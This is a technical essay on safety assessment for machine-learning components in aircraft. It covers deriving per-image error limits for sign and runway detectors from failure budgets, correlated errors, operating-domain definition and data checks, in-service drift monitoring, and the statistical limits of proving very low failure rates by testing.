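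The team also has to decide which inputs to count. Suppose a camera delivers 12,000 images while an airplane taxis, and 24 of them show a "No Entry" sign. A network that missed the sign in all 24 would be wrong on only 0.2% of the images. Pai avoids this problem by calculating the miss rate only over images that contain a sign.

### From a flight to an image

Pai's "No Entry" sign detector is part of an emergency braking system. The system can warn the crew and brake automatically, but he considers only the warnings. Pilots are still supposed to see the signs themselves, so a missing warning is a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

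Pai adapted the system and its budget from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). That paper's fault tree allows a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for missed signs. An average flight lasts four hours and passes two signs, so Pai halves the budget to 2 × 10⁻⁴. He describes the result as a probability per taxi operation, but dividing by the number of signs gives a probability per sign. The two are the same if the airplane passes one sign while taxiing to the runway and one while taxiing from it.

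The four-hour flight time does not appear in this division. It may have been used earlier to set the budget, since 10⁻⁴ per hour over four hours is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. If so, the budget is looser than the FAA's one-hour convention for risks in a single phase of flight would allow, which is 10⁻⁴ per flight, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ per sign.

The next step is to count the images. An airplane taxiing at 30 knots covers about 15 meters per second, and the system has to recognize a sign from no more than 85 meters away. The pilot takes three seconds to react, which uses up 46 meters, and braking takes another 20. The remaining 19 meters leave the system about 1.2 seconds, enough for twelve images at ten per second.

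Conventional software then confirms the sign if the network has detected it in at least six of the twelve images, in any order. The system therefore fails to warn the crew if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the network misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of no warning is

P(no warning) = Σ C(12, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

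Here k is the number of images the network misses, and C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose those k images from the twelve. For k = 7, there are 792 ways.

The result reaches the budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124, so Pai uses that value as the limit for the network's true miss rate. He sets a stricter limit of 0.1 for the miss rate in tests. The gap between the two limits allows for measurement error, and he uses it to calculate that the team needs 26,393 independent test samples.

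| Step | Value | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for a minor failure condition | 10⁻³ | Per flight hour |
| Budget for missed signs | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | Per flight |
| Budget divided by two signs | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Per sign, or per taxi operation with one sign |
| Highest true miss rate | 0.124 | Per image that contains a sign |
| Highest miss rate in tests | 0.1 | Per test image that contains a sign |

At a miss rate of 0.1, the formula gives 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget. This would just about meet the stricter budget under the FAA's one-hour convention, but with no margin for measurement error.

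### How the confirmation rule changes the limit

The confirmation rule lets the network miss one image in ten even though the system may miss only one sign in 5,000. The table gives the highest miss rate that meets the same budget under other rules, assuming independent misses.

| Detections required in 12 images | Highest miss rate per image |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.000017 |
| 9 | 0.026 |
| 7 | 0.083 |
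| 6 | 0.124 |
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.49 |

If the software required a detection in every image instead of six, the network would have to be about 7,000 times more reliable. If one detection were enough, the network could miss almost half the images, but a single false detection would trigger an alert. Suppose the network falsely detects a sign in 1% of images without one. If errors are independent, requiring one detection would give a false alert in 11% of twelve-image sequences, and requiring six would do so in about one in a billion.

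Pai assumes that nothing in view looks like a "No Entry" sign, leaving false detections for later work. He admits that this assumption makes his requirements too optimistic.

Dmitriev and colleagues reached a different limit for the same system. According to Pai, they required only five detections and allowed a miss rate of 0.19. They calculated this limit with the Poisson distribution, an approximation for counting rare events. It does not cap the count, so it assigns some probability even to thirteen misses in twelve images. They acknowledged that the binomial formula above is more precise, but Pai considers their justification weak.

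With five detections required, the binomial formula gives a limit of about 0.17, so the choice of distribution matters less than whether five or six detections are required. At 0.19, the formula gives a failure probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴, which matches the budget before halving but is twice the budget per sign. Both calculations also assume that the twelve images are independent, which can change the result far more than either choice.

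### When the images fail together

If a network misses 10% of images and its misses are independent, the system misses about one sign in 20,000. If the network has the same miss rate per image but misses either all twelve images of a sign or none, the system misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the budget.

The twelve images are close to this second case in one respect. The camera takes them within 1.2 seconds, so the position of the sun, the dirt on the lens and any fading of the sign's paint are the same in every image.

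Partial dependence is enough to put the system over budget. Suppose one sign in a hundred stands in glare, where the network misses half the images, and it misses 9.6% elsewhere. Its average miss rate is 0.1, as required. But the system fails to confirm 39% of the signs in glare, so it misses about 3.9 signs in a thousand overall, nearly 20 times the budget. Even a network that misses every image of one sign in 5,000 and no images of any other sign uses up the whole budget, although its average miss rate is 0.0002, one five-hundredth of the limit.

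In a 2021 report with Daedalean, EASA describes two ways errors can behave over successive images. Some are isolated glitches, where changing a single pixel might correct the output, and the next image is no more likely than usual to be wrong. Others occur in conditions where the network had little training data or the task is harder, and then the next image is also more likely to be wrong. The report recommends measuring average errors separately for different parts of the operating domain to find the weak ones.

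Lighting can create such a weak part. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, found this with networks that estimate an airplane's position relative to the runway's center line. A network trained on images from all the study's lighting conditions had an error score of 15.7 at night, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under overcast skies. An airplane landing at night takes all its images in the condition where the network is worst.

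Pai agrees that the twelve images are not independent, but says he uses the formula only to set requirements, which the manufacturer must verify with realistic, correlated sequences. He also argues that random errors lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst case, one that is consistently wrong. On this basis he calls his limits the minimum requirements and concludes that any network verified to meet them will also meet the budget.

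This reply is good enough for choosing a design target, since developers need a number to work toward before they have a network to test. But meeting the limits per image does not guarantee meeting the budget. The network that struggles in glare satisfies the 0.1 limit and still exceeds the budget. The original requirement that the whole component miss fewer than two signs in 10,000, which is also on Pai's list, would rule that network out. But a team that verifies this requirement directly no longer needs the limit per image for its safety argument, and it needs data from thousands of separate signs, which are harder to collect than thousands of images.

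Pai also limits misses within a sequence to 18.7% of the images, which means at most two out of twelve. A network with independent misses at the permitted rate of 0.1 would exceed that limit in 11% of sequences, so a manufacturer could not apply the limit strictly to every sign.

A more useful requirement would apply the 0.1 limit separately to each condition that might affect the network, such as glare, rain or dusk. The network in the example would then fail the requirement because it misses half the images in glare. This approach would still overlook a condition that nobody thought to separate, such as one badly faded sign at one airport, but it would prevent an overall average from hiding a high miss rate in any condition tested separately.

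### When a single wrong output is enough

The braking system has an easy target and twelve chances to see each sign. At the other extreme, suppose a network produces ten outputs per second, any single error causes a catastrophe, and the whole limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is available to it. The network produces 36,000 outputs per hour, so its limit is

10⁻⁹ ÷ 36,000 ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per output

or about one error in 36 trillion outputs. The braking system's network may be wrong more than a trillion times as often. A factor of a million comes from the difference between minor and catastrophic failure conditions, and most of the rest comes from the confirmation rule.

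Correlation has the opposite effect here. If errors come in runs of a hundred, each run causes one catastrophe instead of a hundred, so the network could make a hundred times as many errors without exceeding the limit on catastrophes. Even then, its error rate could be no higher than about 3 × 10⁻¹², so the correction helps little in practice.

Designers can usually avoid this situation, because an airplane hardly moves off course in a tenth of a second. In their joint report, EASA and Daedalean limit the network to single images and use conventional software to combine its outputs over time. A tracking filter, for example, turns a series of noisy positions into a smoother estimate. If twelve positions have independent errors of about 10 meters each, their average is off by about 3 meters.

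The report also notes that such filters assume errors average out to zero and an error at one moment does not predict the next. If a network places the airplane 20 meters too high in every image, the filter's estimate is also 20 meters too high. Statistical guarantees for the network can show that its average error is small, but not that it is zero. EASA and Daedalean would have developers correct the training data or, if that fails, find the conditions in which the network is consistently wrong and handle them another way.

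Alerts based on repeated errors have similar limits. Paul and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that uses three cameras to steer the airplane along the runway after touchdown. The flight management system reports a failure only when the position data from all three sources disagree for ten consecutive cycles. Waiting ten cycles avoids alerts for brief glitches, but the system gives no alert if all three sources give the same wrong position.

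### A budget per approach

Durand and colleagues compare their budget for a missed runway, 10⁻⁴ per approach, with an estimate of the probability that the network fails during an approach. They do not convert the budget into a limit per image.

Their estimate uses the method in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023). A program selects simulated images at different distances and descent angles, records whether the network detects the runway, and predicts the results for the points in between. It then weights these results by how likely each combination of distance and angle is. Durand and colleagues stopped after 33 rounds to show what happens when a network fails its requirement. The estimate was 5.8 × 10⁻³, 58 times the budget. One remedy was to switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, which brought the estimate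 within the budget.

The estimate and the budget seem to have different units, though. Each simulated case is a single image, so 5.8 × 10⁻³ is the probability that the network misses the runway in a randomly chosen image from an approach. The budget limits the probability that an approach includes a failure. An approach from four nautical miles at 120 knots lasts two minutes, or 1,200 images at ten per second. If misses were independent and equally likely throughout, 99.9% of approaches would include at least one. If the network missed the runway in every image of some approaches and in no images of the others, 0.58% would.

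The hazard table does not define how long the runway must go undetected before it counts as a failure, so either figure, or neither, could be the right one to compare with the budget. In this design, a conventional tracker follows the runway between images, so missing the runway in one image probably does no harm. The team would have to specify, for example, that missing the runway for two seconds is a failure, and then estimate how often that happens during whole approaches. Pai's derivation is more complete in this respect, because his confirmation rule defines exactly which combinations of misses cause the failure.

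### Whether systematic errors belong in a fault tree

All these calculations assume that engineers may assign a probability to a network's errors and include it in a fault tree. Pai acknowledges that this departs from standard practice, and his fault tree still leaves out logic errors in the conventional software around the network.

Standard practice makes sense because a network's errors cluster in particular situations instead of being scattered across the fleet like a relay's failures. If a network cannot recognize a sign in the evening sun at one airport, every airplane that taxis past at that time has the same problem. An average error probability per sign therefore misstates the risk both for crews who face this situation and for those who never do.

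*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* describes an approach that does not need such a probability. It treats the trained network as a set of detailed requirements from which programmers write code. At Level D, the standard has no objectives for such detailed requirements, so it does not matter that nobody can trace the network's weights to its intended functions. The team tests the finished software against its broader requirements, which can include a required accuracy. In Pai's example, the braking system's missing warning is a minor condition, so Level D is enough and the FAA asks for no calculation. A manufacturer could therefore use this approach to get the example approved without Pai's numbers.

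It would still have to decide what accuracy to require, and Level D offers no way to derive that from the harm a wrong output could cause. Pai makes this link with a fault tree. He argues that the tree's calculations work with any probability, whatever its source, and that a network's errors have a probability because the inputs that trigger them occur with some frequency. Durand and colleagues likewise compare their approach to hardware qualification, in which manufacturers measure how well the finished item performs.

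The same argument would apply to a bug in ordinary software, so Pai needs a reason to include network errors in the tree and leave out software bugs. The best reason is practical. Developers fix the bugs they find and have no reliable way to count the rest, whereas a network usually keeps making errors its developers have already measured. Leaving those errors out of the tree amounts to giving them a probability of zero, which the developers know is wrong.

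EASA accepts that numbers are justified when a safety assessment is quantitative. It adds that if a design relies on duplicated items, the manufacturer should check that the items' errors are uncorrelated. That advice concerns separate items, but successive images from one camera need the same check.

The objection about averages is still valid, but engineers can answer much of it by changing what they enter in the tree. They can replace the single event "the network misses the sign" with two events, "the sign is in glare" (1% in the earlier example) and "the system fails to confirm a sign in glare" (39%). The tree then shows where the risk comes from. If the FAA's rules on weather do not let the manufacturer count the 1%, the chance of missing the sign is 39%, which is unacceptable.

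The dispute matters much more for systems like the one Paul and colleagues studied with FAA sponsorship, in which wrong steering on the runway is catastrophic and the required level is A. They count a wrong output on an ordinary but previously unseen image as a failure condition of the learned component. They address it with structured arguments and requirements such as training on all known variations of the input, but none of these arguments or requirements includes an error rate. The FAA would normally expect a numerical analysis for a catastrophic condition, so a manufacturer taking this approach would still need either a number for the network's errors or an agreement to leave them out of the calculation.

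## Defining the operating domain and keeping the claim valid in service

A fault tree that separates "the sign is in glare" from "the system fails to confirm a sign in glare" needs a probability for each. Developers can measure the probability of failure in glare by testing the network. The probability of glare itself depends on airports, schedules and weather, and without it developers can't calculate the network's overall failure probability. In Pai's formula this information is Pr(x), the probability of each input, and Pai considers describing it carefully a key requirement in defining the operating domain.

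### One network, two error rates

In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) generated about 110,000 images of approaches to some 980 runways at 260 large airports. They chose the camera's position and angles uniformly at random within fixed limits. Between 6,000 and 4,500 meters from the runway, the airplane may bank up to 30 degrees either way, so about half of those images have a bank of more than 15 degrees, which is rare for an airliner that late in an approach.

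Suppose a network misses the runway in 2% of the steeply banked images and 0.1% of the others. Its miss rate on images drawn this way is 1.05%. If only one real image in a hundred is steeply banked, its miss rate in service is about 0.12%, nearly nine times lower. Both figures are correct, but for different distributions. With the inputs grouped by condition, the formula becomes

P(failure) = Σ (share of condition c) × (failure rate in condition c)

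where the sum runs over all conditions. Equal spacing is useful in training, because the network needs examples from the whole range. To estimate risk, the team has to weight the results by how often each condition occurs. The image generator also accepts recorded flight paths, which would bring the mix closer to real traffic. No weighting can correct for the weather, though, because every image in the set has clear skies.

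### Writing down the domain

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) developed concepts for the draft SAE–EUROCAE standard. It describes an operating domain by its parameters, each parameter's allowed range and, where relevant, how often the values occur. Environmental parameters include temperature, rain and image brightness. Operational parameters include altitude, speed and bank. System health parameters specify whether the function must still work if, for example, a sensor fails. EASA also wants the operating scenarios to include degraded modes.

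The range of one parameter may depend on the value of another, and EASA wants manufacturers to define such correlated ranges where appropriate. Bougacha and colleagues do this for the approach:

| Distance from the runway | Bank, either way | Heading relative to the runway, either way |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 to 4,500 m | Up to 30° | Up to 24° |
| 4,500 to 2,500 m | Up to 15° | Up to 24° |
| 2,500 to 280 m | Up to 10° | Up to 18.5° |

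Operating conditions can also depend on each other. Suppose 5% of landings at an airport take place around sunset and 20% are toward the west. If these were independent, 1% of landings would be into a setting sun. But on a west coast the evening wind often blows in from the sea, and airplanes land into the wind, so the share could be close to 5%. If a specification gave only the two separate frequencies, anyone who assumed independence could underestimate how often glare occurs by nearly a factor of five.

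Kaakai and colleagues also classify inputs by where they lie relative to the domain. Their example is a network used during takeoff at speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from sea level to 15,000 feet.

| Category | Meaning | Takeoff example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the domain | Mach 0.2 at 5,000 feet |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Corner case | Several parameters at their limits together | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
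| Outlier | Outside the domain | Takeoff from an airport below sea level |
| Inlier | Inside only because of a data error | 20,000 feet recorded as 2,000 |
| Novelty | Inside only because the domain omits a parameter | Takeoff in warmer air than in the training data, if the domain omits temperature |

Engineers could keep outliers away from the network by filtering them out or passing them to another function. Novelties are harder to deal with because they involve a parameter that engineers didn't know to include in the domain, so a runtime monitor may not detect them. A check on the network's output may still catch the effect if the output falls outside its normal range.

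Networks keep working past the edge of their domain. Bougacha and colleagues tested detectors on 8,178 labeled runways just outside it, where at least one parameter exceeded its limit but stayed within twice that limit. A detector trained only on runways inside the domain still found 57% of them. Training on both kinds raised this to 95%, but lowered average precision on the inside runways from 0.70 to 0.63 (1 is perfect), because that test counts each detection of an outside runway as false. The aircraft needs a separate check of whether it is inside the domain, because the detector's output does not reliably show this.

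The choice of domain can also depend on what data the developers can get. In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) restricted their runway detector to clear daylight because their image generator could not produce bad weather or realistic nights. They later added a flight simulator that could produce both. Their domain also required that there be only one runway the airplane could be approaching, and the first version of the data set covered only single-runway airports. According to Bougacha and colleagues, airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial traffic. A narrow domain makes the failure probability easier to state, but each exclusion becomes a requirement on the rest of the aircraft. For example, if the domain excludes cloud, something has to switch the function off when cloud appears.

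### Checking the data against the domain

Cappi and colleagues set four requirements for their data: completeness, representativeness, accurate labels and a suitable source.

A complete data set covers the whole operating domain. Bougacha and colleagues checked this by plotting the camera positions within the approach path and the airports on a world map. Cleaning the data can reduce this coverage. They discarded images in which the satellite picture had badly degraded or missing runway markings. This is reasonable when the picture is faulty, but a real runway with worn paint might look much the same, and a network may find it unusually difficult.

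In a representative data set, each parameter has the distribution specified for the operating domain. Cappi and colleagues assumed that their test set represented the domain and compared the training set with it. The two sets had similar distributions of runway size and position in the image. However, most images in both sets came from the same generator, so their similarity is weak evidence that either set resembles images from real flights.

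The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of a research project for EASA, describes tests of many methods for assessing the completeness and representativeness of data. None of them measured either property in isolation, and all needed expert interpretation. The researchers see a basic difficulty, because an objective assessment requires knowing the true extent and distribution of whatever the data should represent. Aircraft already record position, speed and bank, which partly solves the problem for those variables, but nobody has comparable records of how dirt on a lens or glare on wet concrete appears to a camera.

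Accurate labels depend on accurate runway coordinates. Cappi and colleagues calculated where the runway's corners should appear in each image and concluded that this met their requirement. The calculation is precise, but one wrong coordinate makes the label wrong in every image of that runway. Bougacha and colleagues found that the coordinates in an open worldwide database were usually off by a few meters, and that the same runway could have slightly different positions in different image sources. They considered errors that large enough to make a label unusable, so they corrected the coordinates separately for each source.

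The last requirement concerns whether synthetic images are close enough to real ones. Cappi and colleagues left this for future work. Bougacha and colleagues trained the same type of detector on images from each of five sources and tested it on all five. The detector trained only on images from the X-Plane flight simulator did well on X-Plane images and poorly on the rest. Training on all five sources gave the best average result, but all five are virtual, so the experiment does not show how well the detector would work on images from an aircraft's camera.

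### Counting independent samples

Ten approaches with 1,200 images each give 12,000 images. If haze on one approach makes the network miss the runway in all 1,200 of its images, the measured miss rate is 10%, but the only evidence for it is one hazy approach. Ten more approaches could easily give a rate of zero or 20%.

Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would give an equally precise estimate:

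n = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of images, m the number per approach or runway, and ρ the correlation between errors within that group. If ρ is 0, the errors are independent. If it is 1, the network gets all the images in a group right or all of them wrong.

The table applies the formula to the ten approaches and to the first version of the runway data set. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) describes 14,433 training images from 32 runways and 2,221 synthetic test images from 79 runways. The values of ρ are only illustrative.

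| Correlation ρ | 12,000 images from 10 approaches | 14,433 training images from 32 runways | 2,221 test images from 79 runways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,000 | 14,433 | 2,221 |
| 0.01 | 924 | 2,624 | 1,747 |
| 0.1 | 99 | 314 | 598 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 64 | 153 |
| 1 | 10 | 32 | 79 |

With a correlation of 0.1, the test images count for nearly twice as much as the training images, although there are fewer than a sixth as many. The formula is for estimating an error rate, so it only roughly indicates how varied the training images are. Ducoffe and colleagues chose a few hundred training images per runway as a compromise. Thousands per runway would have been too similar, and with only a few dozen they would have had to mark the corners of many more runways by hand.

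The correction also affects Pai's sign detector, which needs 26,393 independent test samples. With twelve images per sign and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the team would need about 172,000 images from about 14,300 encounters with signs.

Test images must also be independent of the training images. Bougacha and colleagues used about half their airports for training and the rest for testing, so no runway appears in both. They also rendered the same camera positions with all five tools, which helps in comparing the tools but adds no new landing approaches.

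### One flight in ten thousand

Suppose a network always fails in a condition that an airplane meets on 1 flight in 10,000, and otherwise fails on one flight in a million. Its failure probability per flight is

10⁻⁴ × 1 + 0.9999 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴

The rare condition accounts for 99% of the total. Under the FAA's one-hour convention for risks in a single phase of flight, it alone is ten times the limit for a major failure condition. Halving the failure rate on all other flights would reduce the total by only 0.5%.

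The team could easily overlook this condition. Data from 1,000 randomly chosen flights has a 90% chance of not including it. The team would need about 30,000 flights for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

It is more efficient to look for such conditions deliberately, test the network in each one, and estimate separately how often they occur, for example from weather records. Developers also have to add examples of rare cases to the training data so the network can learn them. The MLEAP Consortium notes that this makes the data less representative, which is another reason to weight the test results by real frequencies.

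If the team knows about a condition that the network handles poorly, it can have a monitor switch the network off or exclude the condition in the manual. The exclusion reduces the risk only if the crew recognizes the condition in time. Neither measure is available for a condition that nobody has thought of, and the calculated failure probability omits it.

### Drift in service

The network's weights stay fixed after approval, but its operating conditions keep changing. Airlines add destinations, airports replace their lights, and camera lenses get scratched. If the condition in the last example becomes five times as common, the failure probability rises about fivefold.

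Engineers use the term data drift for such a change in the inputs. In concept drift, the right answer changes, for example when an airport turns a runway into a taxiway. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a conference paper from the University of the Witwatersrand, describes drift monitoring as continuously checking the inputs and outputs for departures from the behavior established in training.

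When the aircraft records the relevant parameter, engineers can check a condition's specified frequency by counting how often it occurs. If the specification gives a frequency of 1 flight in 10,000, they should find about ten cases in 100,000 flights. If they find 25, they should revise the frequency and recalculate the risk, because a count that high would have a probability below 1 in 10,000 if the specified frequency were correct.

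Errors are harder to count than inputs, because someone has to establish the right answer. For a runway detector, engineers can often do this after landing, using the airplane's recorded satellite position and a survey of the runway. For a sign detector, they would need an accurate map of the signs, or people would have to check the images.

Recordings can also show that the domain was defined incorrectly. In Kaakai and colleagues' takeoff example, the speed limit of Mach 0.4 turns out to be too low for heavy cargo aircraft. The manufacturer must then either exclude those aircraft or extend the domain, and an extension requires new data and new tests.

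### What monitoring requires in practice

EASA regards the operating domain as the framework for monitoring data in operation. It also expects manufacturers and operators to keep following existing EU rules, including those on continuing airworthiness and occurrence reporting, and to assess how AI affects their record-keeping and change management. For systems that keep learning in service, the FAA's roadmap calls for additional oversight through runtime monitoring and continued safety evaluation. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* concludes that practical guidance for the operational phase remains vague or relies on processes led by developers and operators.

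Occurrence reports alone are not enough to check a failure probability, because they start with an event that somebody notices. A pilot who ignores a misplaced runway outline and lands normally may see nothing to report. To find out whether the network still meets its budget, a manufacturer would need to:

- record the domain's parameters on ordinary flights as well as eventful ones
- keep a sample of images and establish the right answers for them
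- decide in advance what change in frequencies or errors triggers action
- have a way to restrict or switch off the function across the fleet.

The sample has to be random. An airline might prefer to keep only the images that a monitor flags, because the uncompressed images from one approach take up nearly 4 gigabytes at the resolution of *LARD 2.0*. But then the recordings would omit the errors that the monitor misses, which are the ones that reach the rest of the aircraft.

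### What a retrained network inherits

Recorded mistakes are useful for retraining, but retraining can change every weight. If requirements change after deployment, the MLEAP Consortium recommends rerunning the earlier verification and evaluation. The same reasoning applies when the weights change, because much of the earlier evidence applies only to the old network.

| Old evidence | Use for the retrained network |
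|---|---|
| Operating domain and frequencies | Still valid if the operation has not changed |
| Recorded images and labels | Still valid, but images used for retraining can't also serve as test images |
| Measured error rates | The team must measure them again |
| Hours in service without a failure | They apply only to the old network |

A lower average error rate doesn't by itself justify replacing the network. Suppose the old network was wrong on 100 of 100,000 recorded images. The new one corrects 80 of those errors but makes 40 new ones, so its total is 60. If all 40 new errors are on images taken at dusk, the new network may be more dangerous on evening flights. The team should therefore run both networks on the same images and examine every image that only the new one gets wrong.

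### Starting with advice

A manufacturer can collect evidence at lower risk by first using the network only to advise pilots. If 200 airplanes each make 1,000 landings a year, they will encounter a condition that occurs on 1 flight in 10,000 about 20 times a year. The manufacturer can also test each retrained network on images recorded during past flights, although the number of flights needed depends on the probability target.

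The evidence covers only the conditions in which pilots use the system. If they switch it off in rain because the outline flickers, the recordings will contain little rain and the network will appear better than it is.

Recordings from advisory use also do not fully represent automatic landing, because the network's errors do not affect the airplane's path while a pilot is flying. Once the network guides the airplane, an error can move the airplane off course, and the next images then come from a position that pilots would rarely have reached. The distribution of inputs therefore changes, even at the same airports and in the same weather. Before relying on the advisory record, the team would have to test the complete landing system in simulation and flight, including its recovery from such errors.

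## Demonstrating the target by testing and simulation

The most direct evidence that a system meets its failure budget is a long record of use without failures. If a landing system has guided airplanes correctly ten thousand times, its failure rate is almost certainly below one in a hundred landings. Stricter targets require longer records, and no manufacturer could collect a record long enough for the strictest ones. Engineers have tried to shorten the test by taking into account what they already know about the system and by searching for its failures in a simulator.

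### How long a failure-free test must last

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). Testers set λ to the target and choose T so that a system no better than the target would have at most a 5% chance of getting through the test:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05) ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

If the system then runs for T hours without a failure, they can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below the target. The table applies this to the FAA's limits. The last column uses the fleet from the earlier example, with 5,000 airplanes each flying 3,000 hours a year.

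| Severity class | Target per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one unit | Time across the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | Under 2 hours |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 1 week |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 2 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 200 years |

That fleet flies 375 million hours in its 25 years of service. Even with no failures, this record would support a claimed failure rate of only 8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is still above the limit for catastrophic failures. The full record would also not be available until the airplanes had been retired.

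A system also has to be much better than its target to be likely to pass. A system that exactly meets the target has a 5% chance of finishing the test without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its true failure rate must be about 28 times lower than the target. If one failure occurs, the testers need a total of 4.7 ÷ λ hours instead of 3 ÷ λ, and after two failures they need 6.3 ÷ λ.

For a landing system, the FAA's one-hour convention lets us count each of these hours as one landing. The fleet of 200 airplanes in the last section, which used the network only for advice, made 200,000 landings a year. At that rate, the fleet would need 18 months to support the target for a major condition, 150 years for a hazardous one and 15,000 years for a catastrophic one. These figures assume that the network never changes, that the flights represent its future use, and that somebody notices every failure.

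Development projects have far less flight data. Durand and colleagues set aside 3,488 real images to test their runway detector, but these came from only nine flights. Even if the detector had not failed on any of them, that would show, with 95% confidence, only that it fails on fewer than about 28% of flights.

### Butler and Finelli's case against measurement

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) is the best-known argument that nobody can measure such low failure rates for software. They accepted the idea of a software failure rate, because a program's inputs arrive partly by chance, as in Pai's formula for neural networks.

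Butler and Finelli's example is a system allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter per hour than the FAA's limit for catastrophic failures. Such a system would run for ten billion hours on average before failing. With ten copies on test, the first failure would take about 114,000 years on average, and with 10,000 copies it would take about 114 years. They then considered three possible shortcuts.

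One method is to extrapolate from debugging. Developers fix bugs as they find them, record how quickly the failure rate falls, and use the trend to predict the final program's failure rate. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing. For five other programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find. The method suits neural networks even less, because retraining can change all the weights and there may be no steady trend to extrapolate.

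Another shortcut is to test faster than real time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time is 32 years for a system that receives one input per hour and 16 days for one that receives one input per month. But flight control software processes ten or more inputs per second, and testers also need time to check whether each answer was right.

A landing system lies between these cases. It runs once per flight, for about two minutes, and processes about 1,200 images in that time. Simulating three billion landings at normal speed would take 11,400 years on one computer, or about 14 months on 10,000. Testing the catastrophic target in simulation would therefore take a lot of computing, but it is possible with today's computers if the simulator is accurate enough.

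The third shortcut is redundancy. Butler and Finelli imagined three versions of a program, each of which fails once in a million runs, with the majority deciding the output. If the program runs once per second and the versions fail independently, the system's failure probability is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. If they don't fail independently, it could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² per hour. To narrow that range, testers have to measure how often two versions fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

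The same problem affects a neural network with a monitor. Suppose the network fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour and the monitor misses 1% of its failures, which together would meet the hazardous limit of 10⁻⁷. The team can demonstrate the network's rate in 300,000 failure-free hours. To demonstrate the monitor's miss rate with the same confidence, the monitor must catch about 300 network failures in a row. At one failure per 100,000 hours, that takes 30 million hours, as long as testing the hazardous limit directly. The team can provoke failures to save time, but the result is valid only if the monitor catches provoked failures as often as those that occur in service.

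Butler and Finelli saw two options and disliked both. Regulators could relax the requirement to a level that tests can reach, or everyone could give up on showing by experiment that it is met. Other industries still use statistical testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends it for validating software at the standard's strictest level, but also states that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

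### What prior belief can add

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. In this approach, an assessor describes the unknown failure rate with a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. They first considered an assessor who knows nothing in advance and gives every failure rate equal weight. After t₀ hours without a failure, that assessor should expect the system to survive another t hours with probability

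P = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of lasting another 9,000 hours is one in ten, and its chance of lasting another million is about one in a thousand. A system must run for a billion hours without failing before it has an even chance of running for another billion.

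Under this prior, the assessor needs 3 ÷ λ failure-free hours to be 95% sure that the rate is below λ, the same as in the classical calculation. Bayesian statistics shortens the test only if the assessor's prior reflects real knowledge about the failure rate.

Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much an assessor must already know about a system for a short test to show that it meets a reliability target. Suppose the target is a 50% chance of surviving a million hours, and the test lasts only 1,000. In one of their examples, an assessor who is satisfied after the test must have given the system a 46% chance beforehand, so the test added only four percentage points.

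Such a belief needs evidence, perhaps from the development method's past record. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all n of its previous uses, and the assessor knows nothing else, the expected probability that it succeeds again is

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After 20 successes this is about 95%, so the chance that the next system falls short is still one in 22. Airborne neural networks have almost no such record. With n = 0 the formula gives one half, and one success raises it to two thirds. Littlewood and Strigini thought the formula probably gives too high a figure, because the new system may differ from the old ones in some way that matters.

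They advised designing systems so that the software does not need extreme reliability. They cited British nuclear guidelines that barred safety assessments from assuming that critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate protection had to provide the rest of the required safety, much as a monitor and a backup do for a neural network.

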